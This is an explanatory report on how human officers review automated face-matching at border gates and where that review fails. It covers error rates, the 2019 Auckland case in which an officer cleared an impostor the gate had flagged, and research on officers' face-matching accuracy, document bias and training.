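# How human reviewers fail when overseeing automated face-to-passport checks at borders

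## How a traveller's face is checked against a passport, and where people review the result

Automated border control uses machines to check that travellers arriving at a border are the rightful holders of the passports they present. The most familiar form is a gate that uses a camera to compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph. Officers used to make that comparison by eye at a desk. They still do so when the machine finds a poor match, and they also watch the travellers it lets through. The check is meant to catch impostors, who are travellers presenting someone else's document.

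Britain has had ePassport gates since 2008. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), by the country's independent chief inspector of borders, reported 293 gates in 21 British ports in 2023, with ten more at the British controls in Brussels and Paris. New Zealand has gates at four airports, for both departures and arrivals. Airports in the United States rely instead on staffed desks with face-matching software, and this difference affects what a human reviewer can catch.

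### From the chip to the gate door

At a British airport, a traveller who is eligible to use the automated gates lays her passport on a reader, which accesses the chip inside. The chip holds the details printed on the data page and a digital copy of her photograph. A camera in the gate takes a picture of her face. Software converts each picture to a template, a string of numbers that represents the face, and compares the two templates. This produces a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. Specialists call this one-to-one matching because the machine compares one live face with one stored photograph.

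If the score reaches a set threshold, the machine reports a match and the gate opens, unless another problem prevents it. If the score is below the threshold, the system raises an alert and the traveller goes to an officer.

The software has to tolerate some change in appearance. New Zealand Customs Service tells travellers in *eGate* that the gates can cope with a new hairstyle or a change in weight, and asks them to avoid headwear that obscures the face.

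A gate can refer a traveller, meaning send them to an officer, for reasons other than a failed face match. British gates also refer people who are too young, hold an ineligible nationality, have a passport the reader cannot read, use the gate incorrectly or match an entry on Home Office systems. The referrals officer can look up a code that gives the reason, which helps because a damaged chip and a doubtful face require different questions.

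### What the threshold does

A similarity score is easy to misread as a percentage. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cautions that a score can't be read as the probability that two pictures show the same person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others a scale from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. A threshold set for one product therefore can't be used for another, and often can't be used for the next version of the same product.

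The machine can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it declares two different people to be the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to match a genuine traveller with his or her own photograph. Testers measure the two rates separately, on pairs of images whose true answer they know:

false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below the threshold ÷ all same-person pairs

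false match rate = different-person pairs scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all different-person pairs

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 pairs of each kind through an algorithm that scores from 0 to 100. The figures here are invented.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs below it | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs at or above it | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0.4% | 30 | 3.0% |
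| 70 | 15 | 1.5% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 60 | 6.0% | 1 | 0.1% |

A genuine traveller who scores 74, perhaps because she has aged since the photograph, passes at a threshold of 70 but sets off an alert at 80. An impostor who scores 63 passes at 60 but not at 70. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 cuts the false matches from 30 to one, but it also stops 56 more genuine travellers in every thousand. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, while a better algorithm or better pictures can lower both.

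The agency that owns the gate makes that trade-off. According to another set of NIST slides, the system owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, which may start from a security target. In systems that search a database, the policy may also start from the number of cases the owner is willing to pass to human reviewers, so a single decision can set both the machine's threshold and the staff's workload.

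### Current error rates

NIST runs a continuing evaluation of face-matching algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. For most of the border images, NIST sets the false match rate at one in a million and measures how many pairs of images of the same person fail to match. The rates below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page where Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the evaluation, restates NIST's results as of 19 October 2026.

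| Images compared | Lowest false non-match rate | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph with border webcam image | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border webcam images | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam image with kiosk image | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers the October and November updates, gives the same best results as the first two rows. The kiosk row is less certain. The same article lists the leader at 3.72% with a false match rate of one in a million, while Neurotechnology gives the rate as one in 100,000. An earlier Biometric Update article, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), lists a newcomer at 0.53% on kiosk images, but neither later account repeats that result.

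Most of the spread between the rows comes from how the pictures were taken. Visa photographs are posed, frontal and generally of high quality. At the border, an operator points a webcam at the traveller, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong light. Kiosks take pictures without an operator, so many faces tilt downwards, some are partly out of the frame, and some pictures include a stranger in the background.

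A passport gate probably falls somewhere between the first row and the third, because the chip holds a posed portrait much like a visa photograph but nobody frames the live picture. This is a guess, since the algorithm behind a particular gate may be far from the best. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, roughly three in ten of the algorithms with a result on visa and border images have a false non-match rate above 2.5% when the false match rate is one in a million.

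Figures at a real gate are likely to differ for other reasons too. NIST tests software on stored images, without the gate's camera. When NIST published a study of face matching at flight boarding in 2021, Patrick Grother, one of its computer scientists, called the camera "an influential variable". He recommended that officials run their own tests with their own equipment in their own halls. The border agency may also have chosen a looser or stricter threshold than the testers did. And a false match rate measured on pairs from a database is a poor guide to how often the software would confuse close relatives, although some travellers do present a relative's passport.

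Error rates also vary between groups of people. A gate usually can't adjust its threshold to each traveller, so it applies the same one to everybody. Biometric Update reports that, in the September results, 97.3% of the algorithms analysed had the greatest measured disparity for West African subjects among the regional groups, and 98.8% had a greater disparity for women than for men. A single published error rate can therefore hide considerable differences between groups using the same gate.

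The share of travellers who get through without meeting an officer is even lower than these figures imply. In *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads*, the Canadian lawyer Tamir Israel (2020) illustrates this with a system that could in theory verify 98% of travellers but in practice processes only 85%, because the rules exclude some age groups and require officers to check some other travellers manually.

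### Where officers review the result

Britain assigns three officers to its gates, and each sees the traveller at a different moment.

The roving officer stands by the queue, where travellers wait before the machine compares their faces with their passports. The officer's main duty is to safeguard children and other vulnerable people, but the role also covers anyone else who merits a closer look. Neal's inspectors watched one roving officer open the passport of a traveller who was entitled to use the gates, find pages missing and send the traveller to a forgery specialist. A gate that reads the chip and compares the face would not be expected to detect missing pages.

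The monitoring officer follows the gates on one or two screens and has some power to intervene in their operation. Border Force, which staffs the controls, tells these officers in its procedures that they are not machine minders and have the same responsibilities as an officer at a manual desk. But they see much less of each passenger than a desk officer does, because they divide their attention among several gates, and most of the people who go through have already passed the automated check. During the inspection at Stansted, a gate's exit doors stuck open. A monitoring officer left the station, stopped the passenger and confirmed with a colleague that the system had properly granted entry to the last person through. The open doors might have led to what Border Force calls a control breach, in which a gate lets a passenger through in error.

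The referrals officer meets the traveller face to face and has more evidence than any other reviewer, including the passport itself, a view of the face from any angle, and the traveller's answers and manner. Most British desks also have a camera with face-matching software, known as Imposter Detection Equipment, which can make a second machine comparison. Officers are supposed to consider using it, but the inspectors saw nobody use it at the three airports they visited.

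An agency can also put the reviewer in an office out of sight of the gates. The reviewer sees two images on a screen, the photograph from the chip and the picture from the gate, and decides whether they show the same person. One officer can cover many gates this way. But the reviewer has to judge from two still pictures, one of them possibly years old, and cannot ask the traveller to turn her head or explain where she has been.

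Officers can also refer travellers to the machine. In New Zealand, a customs officer who cannot verify a traveller's identity with reasonable certainty by eye may ask that person to go through an eGate as a second check.

### The American arrival desk

At American airports, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officer sees every traveller in person from the start. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) audited this procedure, called Simplified Arrival, in *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022).

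Before passengers reach the desk, CBP uses flight manifests to assemble a gallery of photographs of the people it expects, drawn from passports, visas and earlier encounters with the department. The officer photographs the traveller, and the software searches the whole gallery for that face, which is called one-to-many matching. If it finds a match, the officer then decides whether to admit the traveller. If it finds none, the officer scans the passport and the software makes a one-to-one comparison between the live picture and the photograph in the document, much as a gate would. If this comparison also fails, a traveller aged 14 or over goes to secondary inspection, a fuller examination by another officer. Officers cannot always scan a document, because passports get damaged and members of the military may travel on government orders and a state-issued ID, without a chipped document.

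Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two pictures, because every photograph in it is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate for a single comparison is *f* and the gallery holds photographs of *N* other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when *f* is very small. With 400 expected passengers and a rate of one in a million, the chance is about one in 2,500. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because people on the same flight may be related or look alike. Galleries are used because they are fast, as most travellers don't need to have a document scanned for the face check.

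The important difference for human review is whether an officer takes part after the software finds a match. A British traveller whose face matches can walk through a gate without speaking to anyone. At the American desk, an officer still looks at the traveller and decides whether to admit them, although the software has already displayed its result.

### Flagged and cleared, or passed and unnoticed

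Review fails when the machine raises an alert on an impostor but the reviewer decides that the two faces belong to the same person and overrides it. It also fails when the machine makes a false match and the gate opens without an officer noticing. Both failures result in a false acceptance. The impostor enters the country under someone else's name, any watchlist search by name has checked the wrong person, and the border record shows an arrival by somebody who may never have travelled.

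When an officer clears an alert, a system that keeps its records will hold both images, the alert and the decision, so an investigator can return to them. But an impostor whom the machine passed looks the same in the data as a genuine traveller. This limits what the American audit could count. Between May 2019 and September 2021, CBP processed 51.1 million arriving travellers with the technology, sent about 23,000 of them to secondary inspection after a facial mismatch and identified 39 impostors. Its training material gives the example of a man who presented his brother's valid American passport. DHS OIG states that its analysis leaves out impostors whom the system never flagged and those whom secondary inspection failed to recognise, so nobody can work out from the 39 how many got past.

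Impostors also differ in how much harm they do. Six of the 39 had criminal records, and prosecutors initially accepted three cases. At least twelve turned out to be American citizens, and CBP admitted them. An agency setting a threshold has to weigh a small number of errors whose harm ranges from slight to very serious.

Wrongly stopping a genuine traveller does far less harm than admitting an impostor, but it happens far more often. At the rates in NIST's first comparison, the best algorithm would stop 1,400 of every million genuine travellers and the median one 7,800. Israel calculated that a 2% error rate, applied to everyone entering Canada, would produce thousands of wrong results a day. The traveller loses time, has to answer questions and may be held briefly while the officer makes enquiries, and the agency has to staff the desk. Neal found that Luton used up to four referrals officers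 and Stansted up to six, largely because out-of-date immigration records were sending eligible European passengers away from the gates. These referrals had nothing to do with face matching, but they took up the time of the same officers who were supposed to be looking for impostors.

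## The Auckland case of 2019, in which an officer cleared an impostor the gate had flagged

On 26 January 2019 an impostor used an eGate at Auckland International Airport, and the gate flagged him. A customs officer compared two pictures, decided they showed the same man and let him leave New Zealand. Agencies seldom discuss such failures in detail, but this one became public because the police were looking for the traveller. A month later Terry Brown, who managed border operations at New Zealand Customs, told several reporters what had gone wrong.

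### How he left

The impostor was James Nolan, a 26-year-old British visitor charged with assault and fraud. He got bail on 25 January despite police opposition, according to 1News' *Customs promises to 'fool-proof' its processes*. He had to surrender his passport as a condition. Brown said Nolan therefore counted as a low flight risk, although the police had worried he might have more than one passport, as Newshub's *Police on both sides of the world looking for notorious British tourist* reported.

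Nolan left the next afternoon on an associate's passport. The passport was genuine, nobody had reported it lost or stolen, and its owner was still visiting New Zealand. The gate compared the photograph on the chip with a picture of Nolan's face, and the similarity score was below the threshold. Brown called this a "low match" in an interview for RNZ's *Unruly tourist flees NZ using someone else's passport* (2019).

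The system then automatically sent the case to an officer at a remote location. According to NZ Herald's account of the later reviews, the officer used a computer program called the Decision Review Tool and decided from the two photographs alone. The officer accepted them as a match, and Nolan went through.

Nolan then missed a hearing at Auckland District Court, and by 29 January there was a warrant for his arrest. The police appealed to the public twice for help finding him, the second time about three weeks after he had flown out. Customs first learned in late February that he had left, when the police asked it to check. Brown then looked at both images himself and told RNZ he saw "a fleeting similarity".

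### Why the safeguards did not stop him

The alert worked as intended. The gate scored the impostor's picture too low to open on its own, so the alert left the decision to an officer in a remote office.

As is usual in remote review, that officer had only two still pictures and could not question the traveller. Brown told 1News that Nolan did not look obviously different from his police photograph, apart from his expression in the gate's picture. An officer in the hall could have asked him to relax his face and look up again.

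Customs had a further check, which Brown called a second-tier examination. An officer would compare the traveller's face with the passport in person and ask for more identification. Brown said there was enough doubt about the images that the remote officer should have ordered this check. But the officer who had just compared the images also decided whether to order it, so it could catch an impostor only if that officer had doubts about the match.

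The police had also asked for border alerts in Nolan's name, which are watchlist entries and separate from the gate's signal that a face does not match. The police said they arranged these after Nolan missed his hearing, by which time he had left the country. Brown said an entry for Nolan would not have stopped him anyway, because the passport was in someone else's name. He also said Nolan would have triggered an alert if he had tried to leave on his own passport. That is hard to reconcile with the police's timing, unless an earlier entry was already in place because of the bail conditions.

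An entry against the associate's passport would have worked, but Customs had no reason to make one because nobody had reported the passport missing. New Zealand Customs Service (2024) said in answer to an information request that the gates also compare the passport with flight and visa records, but those records concern the passport's owner, regardless of who is carrying it. The officer overrode the face comparison, which was the only automated step that depended on who was standing in the gate.

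### How Customs explained it

Brown and the Minister of Customs, Kris Faafoi, both described the decision as human error. In RNZ's *Mistake by border official allows British tourist to leave NZ*, Brown also argued that the technology had "proved its value" because it had detected the problem. This is a fair defence of the gate's camera and software, but a weaker defence of the whole arrangement, since Customs had built the remote review into the gates and let one person clear an alert from two pictures.

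The officer had spent less than two years in the customs sector, though Customs had hired him or her specifically for this type of role. It is hard to judge the officer's experience from this, because two years is a short time to work at the border, but someone in a dedicated role might have compared a great many faces by then. Length of service also doesn't show how often the officer had been right.

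Brown told RNZ that Customs placed "a high degree of confidence" in face-matching technology and had invested in the gates to remove "the human interface". An earlier Cabinet paper, published by New Zealand Customs Service, described automated comparison as widely accepted to be more reliable than an officer comparing a traveller with a passport photograph. If Customs trusted the gates more than an officer's eye, one would expect it to require strong grounds before an officer could overrule them, so it is odd that the remote officer in the Nolan case could do so alone.

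The agency's confidence doesn't explain the officer's mistake either, at least not in any simple way. An officer who trusted the gate too much would have accepted its verdict and stopped Nolan. A later section describes experiments on when people follow a machine and when they overrule it. Those experiments can show that people sometimes wrongly follow a machine and sometimes wrongly overrule it, but they can't show what this officer was thinking.

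Brown told RNZ that the gates commonly flagged travellers and that, in most cases, a second look was enough to accept the image as the passport holder's. An officer in that job would therefore have got used to clearing people. It is unknown whether this habit influenced the decision about Nolan.

Brown's example of a routine alert involves a daughter who accidentally uses her mother's passport at a gate and is accepted. The mother then tries the daughter's passport and is rejected. Brown presented this as a mix-up for staff to sort out, but it also revealed a machine error. The machine correctly rejected the mother, but it had already falsely matched the daughter to her mother's passport. Customs learned of the false match only because the mother was then rejected, so a reviewer who dismissed her alert as the machine being oversensitive would have missed the only sign of it.

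The immediate causes of the officer's error are unclear from the public accounts, which do not establish whether the officer was distracted or busy, how the Decision Review Tool displayed the two pictures, or how prominently it showed that the gate had found a low match. Any of these might have contributed, and later sections discuss evidence that such factors can affect reviewers' decisions.

### The earlier case that Customs had not mentioned

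In February 2019 Brown told RNZ that Nolan's departure was the first case Customs had identified of a person deliberately evading its controls by fraudulently using a valid passport. A Customs spokesperson told 1News that the agency was unaware of any other such attempt with a passport that nobody had reported missing or stolen.

Six weeks later Faafoi released two reports on the eGate system, which also mentioned a 2016 case in which a person of interest to the authorities had left New Zealand by deliberately using someone else's genuine passport. The reports identified the circumstances as needing clarification. Faafoi said Customs had since given him more information, but he did not include it in his announcement.

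The two statements are hard to reconcile. Brown may not have known about the 2016 case, or Customs may not have recorded it in a way that made the resemblance obvious. The announcement doesn't settle this, and it leaves out whether the 2016 traveller used a gate and whether an officer cleared an alert raised by a machine. The case contradicts what Customs said in February, but without those details it can't count as a second example of the same mistake by a reviewer.

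Brown had also tried to put the failure in proportion by comparing it with 40 million passengers, a little under three years of traffic at the 14 million a year that Customs reported. That comparison is weak evidence that officers catch impostors, because nearly all of those people were travelling on their own passports, and an officer who cleared every alert without looking would have been right about all of them. A better measure would be how many impostors tried to get through and how many succeeded. Customs had no count of that, and it had found out about Nolan because the police asked.

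Brown also brought up Phillip Smith, a prisoner who fled in 2014 on a passport he had obtained in his birth name. A face check is of little use when the passport carries the traveller's own photograph. Paul Williams, a later Customs manager, similarly said that neither a gate nor an officer would easily detect that a genuine passport had been obtained by fraud (RNZ, 2025). The Nolan case was easier to catch, because the face and the photograph belonged to different people and the gate had flagged the mismatch.

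### The change of April 2019

Customs first responded by beginning a review and reminding its officers of the importance of visual checks, according to Newshub's *Kris Faafoi unhappy with Customs over rowdy tourist James Nolan's escape* (2019). By issuing a reminder, Customs treated the failure as a lack of care. The reviews led to a more substantial response.

On 11 April 2019, Faafoi announced that whenever a gate found an inconsistency between its picture of a traveller and the data in the passport, an officer would compare the face with the passport in person. 1News reported the change that day in *Tighter airport eGate checks after 'unruly tourist' skips the country* (2019). Customs would also stop using the Decision Review Tool, which it had already suspended. The Customs website dates the official text, New Zealand Customs Service's *Customs confirms changes after eGate system review*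 (2020), to the following February.

Under the new rule, remote officers no longer decided from two still images or chose whether anyone should look further. Suppose, using invented figures, that gates flag 100 impostors, and the remote officers wrongly accept 20 and send the other 80 to a colleague in the hall. If that colleague wrongly accepts one in ten, another eight get through, for a total of 28. Under the new rule, all 100 meet an officer in person, and ten get through if that officer also wrongly accepts one in ten.

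The real gain could well be smaller, because the 20 whom the remote officers accepted would tend to be the ones who looked most like the passport photograph. An officer in the hall would probably find them harder to judge than the rest. But the old system let in all 20, so an officer in the hall could hardly do worse. The rule could do harm only if the extra work made officers less careful with everyone else.

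That possibility is the main reason staffing matters. An in-person check requires someone in each hall whenever the gates are open. Faafoi's announcement listed resourcing without the tool, along with training, among the areas for improvement, but didn't give the number of officers or the cost.

The share of arriving passengers who used eGates rose from 36.7% in the year to June 2015 to 58.1% in the year to June 2019, according to the New Zealand Customs Service's *Customs processes and risk assesses a record 14.46 million international passengers*. If half of those 14.46 million were arriving, about 4.2 million people came in through the gates. If one in a hundred of them set off a face alert, which is an invented rate, officers would have to check about 42,000 arriving passengers in person a year, or about 115 a day. That isn't an enormous number across several airports, but the alerts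 would come in bunches because flights do.

The reports also included a request to clarify the level of "false accepts and override errors". Faafoi said that Customs had supplied additional information and assured him that the border remained secure, but his announcement gave no rates for either type of error. Without those rates, it is impossible to tell whether the officer who cleared Nolan, a wanted man, made a rare mistake or a common one.

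New Zealand still allowed the officer who met the traveller to overrule the gate. The United States went further and stopped officers at its arrival desks from overriding a mismatch, according to ID Tech Wire's *CBP Agents Can No Longer Override Simplified Arrival*.

### Whether the rule still holds

Later statements by Customs are consistent with the 2019 rule but do not fully confirm it. In its 2024 answer, New Zealand Customs Service wrote that a traveller cannot go through the gate when the system fails to match their face with the passport photograph. While the Decision Review Tool was in use, a remote officer could still let such a traveller through. The answer did not cover who deals with the traveller afterwards, or whether this must happen face to face.

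Customs said in 2025 that it used visual inspections as well as eGates, which fits the rule but would also fit many others. Its current advice that an unsure officer may send a traveller to a gate does not settle the matter either. It is still unclear what happens when the gate has already rejected the traveller and the officer remains unsure.

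## How accurately officers match faces without a machine's advice

New Zealand's 2019 rule made an officer in the hall responsible for every traveller whose face the gate had flagged. That officer has to compare a stranger's face with a small photograph, and people are much worse at this than most of them expect. Psychologists have measured error rates by showing people two faces, without a machine's verdict, and asking whether the faces belong to the same person.

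### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognize a friend in a blurred photograph, or in one taken fifteen years ago, because they have seen the face with enough different lighting, expressions and haircuts to know how it varies. When they compare unfamiliar faces, they have only the two images to go on. If the jaw looks wider in one, they can't tell whether the images show two people or one person photographed from different distances.

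*Solving the Border Control Problem*, a 2016 study, lists four changes that make strangers harder to match: a different camera, a different viewpoint, different lighting, and the passage of time between the pictures. A passport check can involve all four. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018) report in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* that accuracy falls by around 20% when the photographs are taken several months apart instead of on the same day. A passport photograph can be much older than that, because passports are typically valid for ten years.

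Different people can look alike, which makes strangers' faces hard to match. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching With Driving Licence and Passport Photographs* (2019), participants tried to pair good colour photographs with the same people's British driving licence pictures, and got an average of 19 out of 30 pairings wrong. This task is harder than a yes-or-no check because one wrong pairing can lead to another. On yes-or-no tests, where guessing would give the wrong answer half the time, *Verifying unfamiliar identities* (Trinh, Dunn and White, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 20 to 30%, even in good viewing conditions. *Queues crowds and angry mobs* (Fysh et al., 2023) cites averages of up to 35% on some sets of pictures.

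People seldom realise how poor they are at matching unfamiliar faces. Feng and Burton (2021), in *Understanding the document bias in face matching*, suggest that people recognise familiar faces so easily that they assume they will do as well with strangers.

### The Sydney passport officers

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on ordinary working days. The officers' main job was to decide whether applicants were eligible for a passport, which included comparing people with their ID and comparing new photographs with old ones. They had done this for an average of eight years and seven months. All but three had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces part by part.

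In the first test, 30 officers sat at their desks while 34 students acted as applicants. Each student handed over a card with a code number, which the officer typed into a laptop. The laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking student of the same sex, and the officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The students couldn't see the screen and didn't know when they were playing an impostor, so they couldn't give themselves away by looking nervous.

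The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones. On average, each officer judged 13 or 14 impostors and wrongly accepted nearly two.

The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from only 17 students, who varied in appearance. It was harder in other ways, because the pictures were small and the officers could not question anybody. Half of the applicants were impostors, a far higher share than at any real border. The 14% figure shows that trained staff often make this mistake under fair conditions, but it does not estimate how many impostors get through passport control.

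Two years later, 27 officers and 38 university students compared pairs of photographs on a screen. Twenty-one of the earlier "applicants" had sent in a new picture of themselves and a scan of their passport or driving licence. The officers and students compared each new picture with an official photograph or with one from the first test, with no time limit. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the officers took much longer. The officers were slightly more accurate in only one of the four conditions, when a new picture and an official one showed the same person.

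This time most of the errors were false rejections. Officers and students together rejected 29% of the same-person pairs but accepted only about 11% of the different-person pairs. White and colleagues suggest that as a photograph gets older, it looks less like its owner but no more like anyone else. At a border, officers would therefore be more likely to doubt genuine travellers with old passports, who are also more likely to set off an alert at a gate.

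The third test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, allowed a comparison with the general population. It has 40 pairs of photographs, taken minutes apart with different cameras. Thirty officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the 194 people in the published norms, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The officers saw each pair for only six seconds on a shared screen, whereas later studies have let people work at their own pace. These conditions may have lowered the officers' scores, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large professional advantage.

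Accuracy also varied very widely between officers. Lander and colleagues report that scores on the Glasgow test ranged from below 60%, not far above guessing, to 95%. The lowest scorer had more than 20 years' experience, and the highest scorer was one of the least experienced officers. White and colleagues found no link between years in the job and accuracy on any of the three tests, though with about 30 officers in each, they could have missed a weak one. However, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, cite four studies of staff who make quick, routine comparisons, and none found that accuracy improved with experience.

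The most likely reason is that officers rarely find out whether they were right, because a successful impostor simply leaves the airport.

### Border staff and live travellers

Issuing passports differs somewhat from checking them at an airport, where officers see travellers one after another. The closest evidence comes from Germany, where Federal Police officers staff passport control. Lander and colleagues cite a study by Wirth and Carbon in which these officers also made matching errors and differed widely from one another. There appears to be no published accuracy test of border staff from 2025 or 2026, so the older results remain the best available.

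Officers have done even worse when software chose the faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport staff looked for a person among real passport photographs that an algorithm had selected. Towler and colleagues report that passport officers made errors on more than half of these decisions, the same rate as untrained people. Searching a list is harder than judging one pair, so the figure doesn't apply at a gate, but it is a reason to doubt that 14% is an upper limit. The Sydney impostors were the best lookalikes in a small group of students, and an impostor whom a machine has falsely matched probably looks much more like the photograph.

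Photograph tests most closely resemble the work of a remote reviewer, such as the officer who cleared Nolan from two still images. They are a rougher guide to how officers perform at a desk. Twenty-eight of the Sydney officers took both the Glasgow test and the live test, and those who scored well on the Glasgow test tended to be better at catching impostors in the live one. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the officers ranked in the same order on both tests. There was no such link for genuine applicants, probably because nearly every officer got those right.

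Even in the live test, officers could not ask where an applicant was born or watch how somebody behaved when trying to deceive them, as they can at a real desk. They also did not have to deal with the queue and noise of an arrivals hall. The real rate of false acceptance could therefore be higher or lower than the rate measured in Sydney.

An officer's doubt may help identify decisions that are likely to be wrong. Lander and colleagues describe research in which people's confident answers tended to be right and their hesitant ones less so, although people are poor judges of their overall face-matching ability. Nobody had yet established whether this holds for passport officers. The question matters because New Zealand's old system sent a traveller for a second look only if the remote officer felt unsure.

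### What the passport page does to the decision

The photographs in Sydney appeared alone on a laptop. A passport photograph sits beside a name, a date of birth and other details, which affect how people judge the face.

McCaffery and Burton (2016), in *Passport checks*, showed 96 British adults pairs of faces. In half the pairs, one face was set in a passport page. Participants decided whether the faces belonged to the same person and, when there was a passport, whether the personal details looked right. They were more likely to answer "same person" when they saw the passport.

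To separate ability from this kind of leaning, psychologists use two measures. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person tells matches from mismatches. Criterion, written *C*, reflects how much evidence the person demands before saying "same person". Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that someone accepts and *F* the share of different-person pairs that he or she accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

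*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*C* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

With faces alone, the average sensitivity was 2.61 and the average criterion was zero, which means no bias towards either answer. With a valid passport page, the average sensitivity was 2.32 and the average criterion was −0.18, where a negative value means a bias towards "same person".

Those averages imply that participants accepted about 90% of genuine pairs and 10% of mismatched pairs without the passport page, and about 91% and 16% with it. The page therefore helped slightly with genuine pairs but led to about six more false acceptances per hundred mismatched pairs.

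Later experiments are evidence against the obvious explanation that people trust official documents. Feng and Burton (2019), in *Identity Documents Bias Face Matching*, found the same leaning with driving licences and student cards, but it disappeared when they removed the personal details. In their 2021 experiments, a plain card with a name, birth date and address was enough to produce it. The same text without a card had no effect, and neither did a card with blurred or Bulgarian text. But a card with unrelated English nouns in place of the name and address did produce the leaning.

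Identity documents seem to affect face matching only when readable words appear inside something that looks like a card, and nobody has fully explained why. Feng (2021) concluded in a doctoral thesis that documents mainly affect the stage at which people decide whether faces match, and that the effect occurs only with unfamiliar faces.

Checking a name can have a similar influence. Trinh and colleagues asked 91 students to compare pairs of names and pairs of faces while imagining they were checking employees into a building. When the names came first and matched, the students were more likely to say that the faces matched too, although the names gave no information about the faces. This matters at borders because an impostor with a genuine passport has a name that agrees with the passport record, so an officer who checks the name first gets a reassuring answer just before looking at the face.

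The faces also affect how well people check the passport details. In McCaffery and Burton's experiment, participants noticed a wrong year of birth or a misspelt birthplace only about a quarter of the time, and were more likely to miss errors when the two faces matched. McCaffery and Burton therefore recommend separating the two checks where possible. However, their participants were members of the public, and Feng and Burton's were students. Officers may plausibly be influenced in the same way, but these experiments did not test any officers.

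### Choosing officers by ability

Because officers' accuracy varies so widely and does not improve with experience, the natural remedy is to select people who are already good at matching faces. Mike Burton, one of the Sydney researchers, argued in the University of Aberdeen's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks* that agencies that concentrate on training "may be ploughing efforts in the wrong direction".

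The most promising recruits would be super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Bournemouth University (2016) reported that they beat typical participants by 10% on one matching task and 18% on another, but the study included only seven of them. According to Lander and colleagues, three of the seven were individually better than the comparison group on one test and five on the other, but only two were better on both.

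*Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* (2025) reports a larger comparison, in which 32 super-recognisers averaged 82% on the Oxford Face Matching Test and ordinary participants averaged 75%. The gap was 1.26 times the typical spread of scores within a group, which is large by the standards of psychology. But the super-recognisers still got nearly one pair in five wrong, and three of them did no better than the ordinary average.

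Remembering a face and comparing two faces are different skills. McCaffery (2016), in *Unfamiliar face matching in the applied context*, notes that people who are superior at recognising faces have not consistently been superior at matching them. An agency that recruits for border work should therefore test applicants' matching directly. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, a 2026 study of the Berlin Police, compared laboratory tests with another set of tests called beSure. Of the 270 officers who completed every part, 68 met the laboratory criteria for super-recognisers. The officers had volunteered, so the result does not show how common super-recognisers are in a workforce.

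A single short test would also be an unreliable way to select people who match faces well. Lander and colleagues give a correlation of 0.45 between scores on an easy matching test and a harder one, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the first would be expected to score less than half a standard deviation above average on the second. Many people also do well one day and badly the next. Lander and colleagues conclude that an agency would probably need to give several tests over a long period, and to include faces from different ethnic groups because people tend to be worse at matching faces from groups other than their own. They add that it was still unknown whether laboratory scores predict performance at passport control.

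These are good reasons not to expect too much of selection, but they apply less if an agency only wants to keep its weakest matchers away from flagged travellers. It could do that without distinguishing very good officers from exceptional ones. Repeated scores near 60% would be a strong sign that an officer matches faces poorly.

### What training achieves

Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven professional courses, most of them run by government agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult.

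The researchers then tested four courses by measuring people's accuracy before and after, and comparing the change with a control group's. They measured each course's effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's improvement that depended on which group they were in. A value of 0 means the course made no difference.

| Course | Trainees | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
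| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | Three matching tests | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff of an Australian agency | Three matching tests | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Three days, face to face | 32 British police officers and staff | Glasgow test, modified | 0.09 |
| Three days, face to face | The same group | Upright and upside-down faces | 0.08 |
| Three days, face to face | The same group | Images typical of police casework | 0.02 |

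Only the results of 0.09 and 0.08 were statistically significant. The half-day course is the most relevant to borders because it was meant for staff who check identity from passport-style photographs. Its trainees had done such work for an average of seven years. Depending on the test, their results were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it improved accuracy. The control group came from an online panel instead of the same agency, which weakens the comparison, but the trainees' own scores did not rise.

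Even so, 93% of those trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group. A course like that could do harm if it makes officers more willing to override an alert, although the researchers didn't test whether it does.

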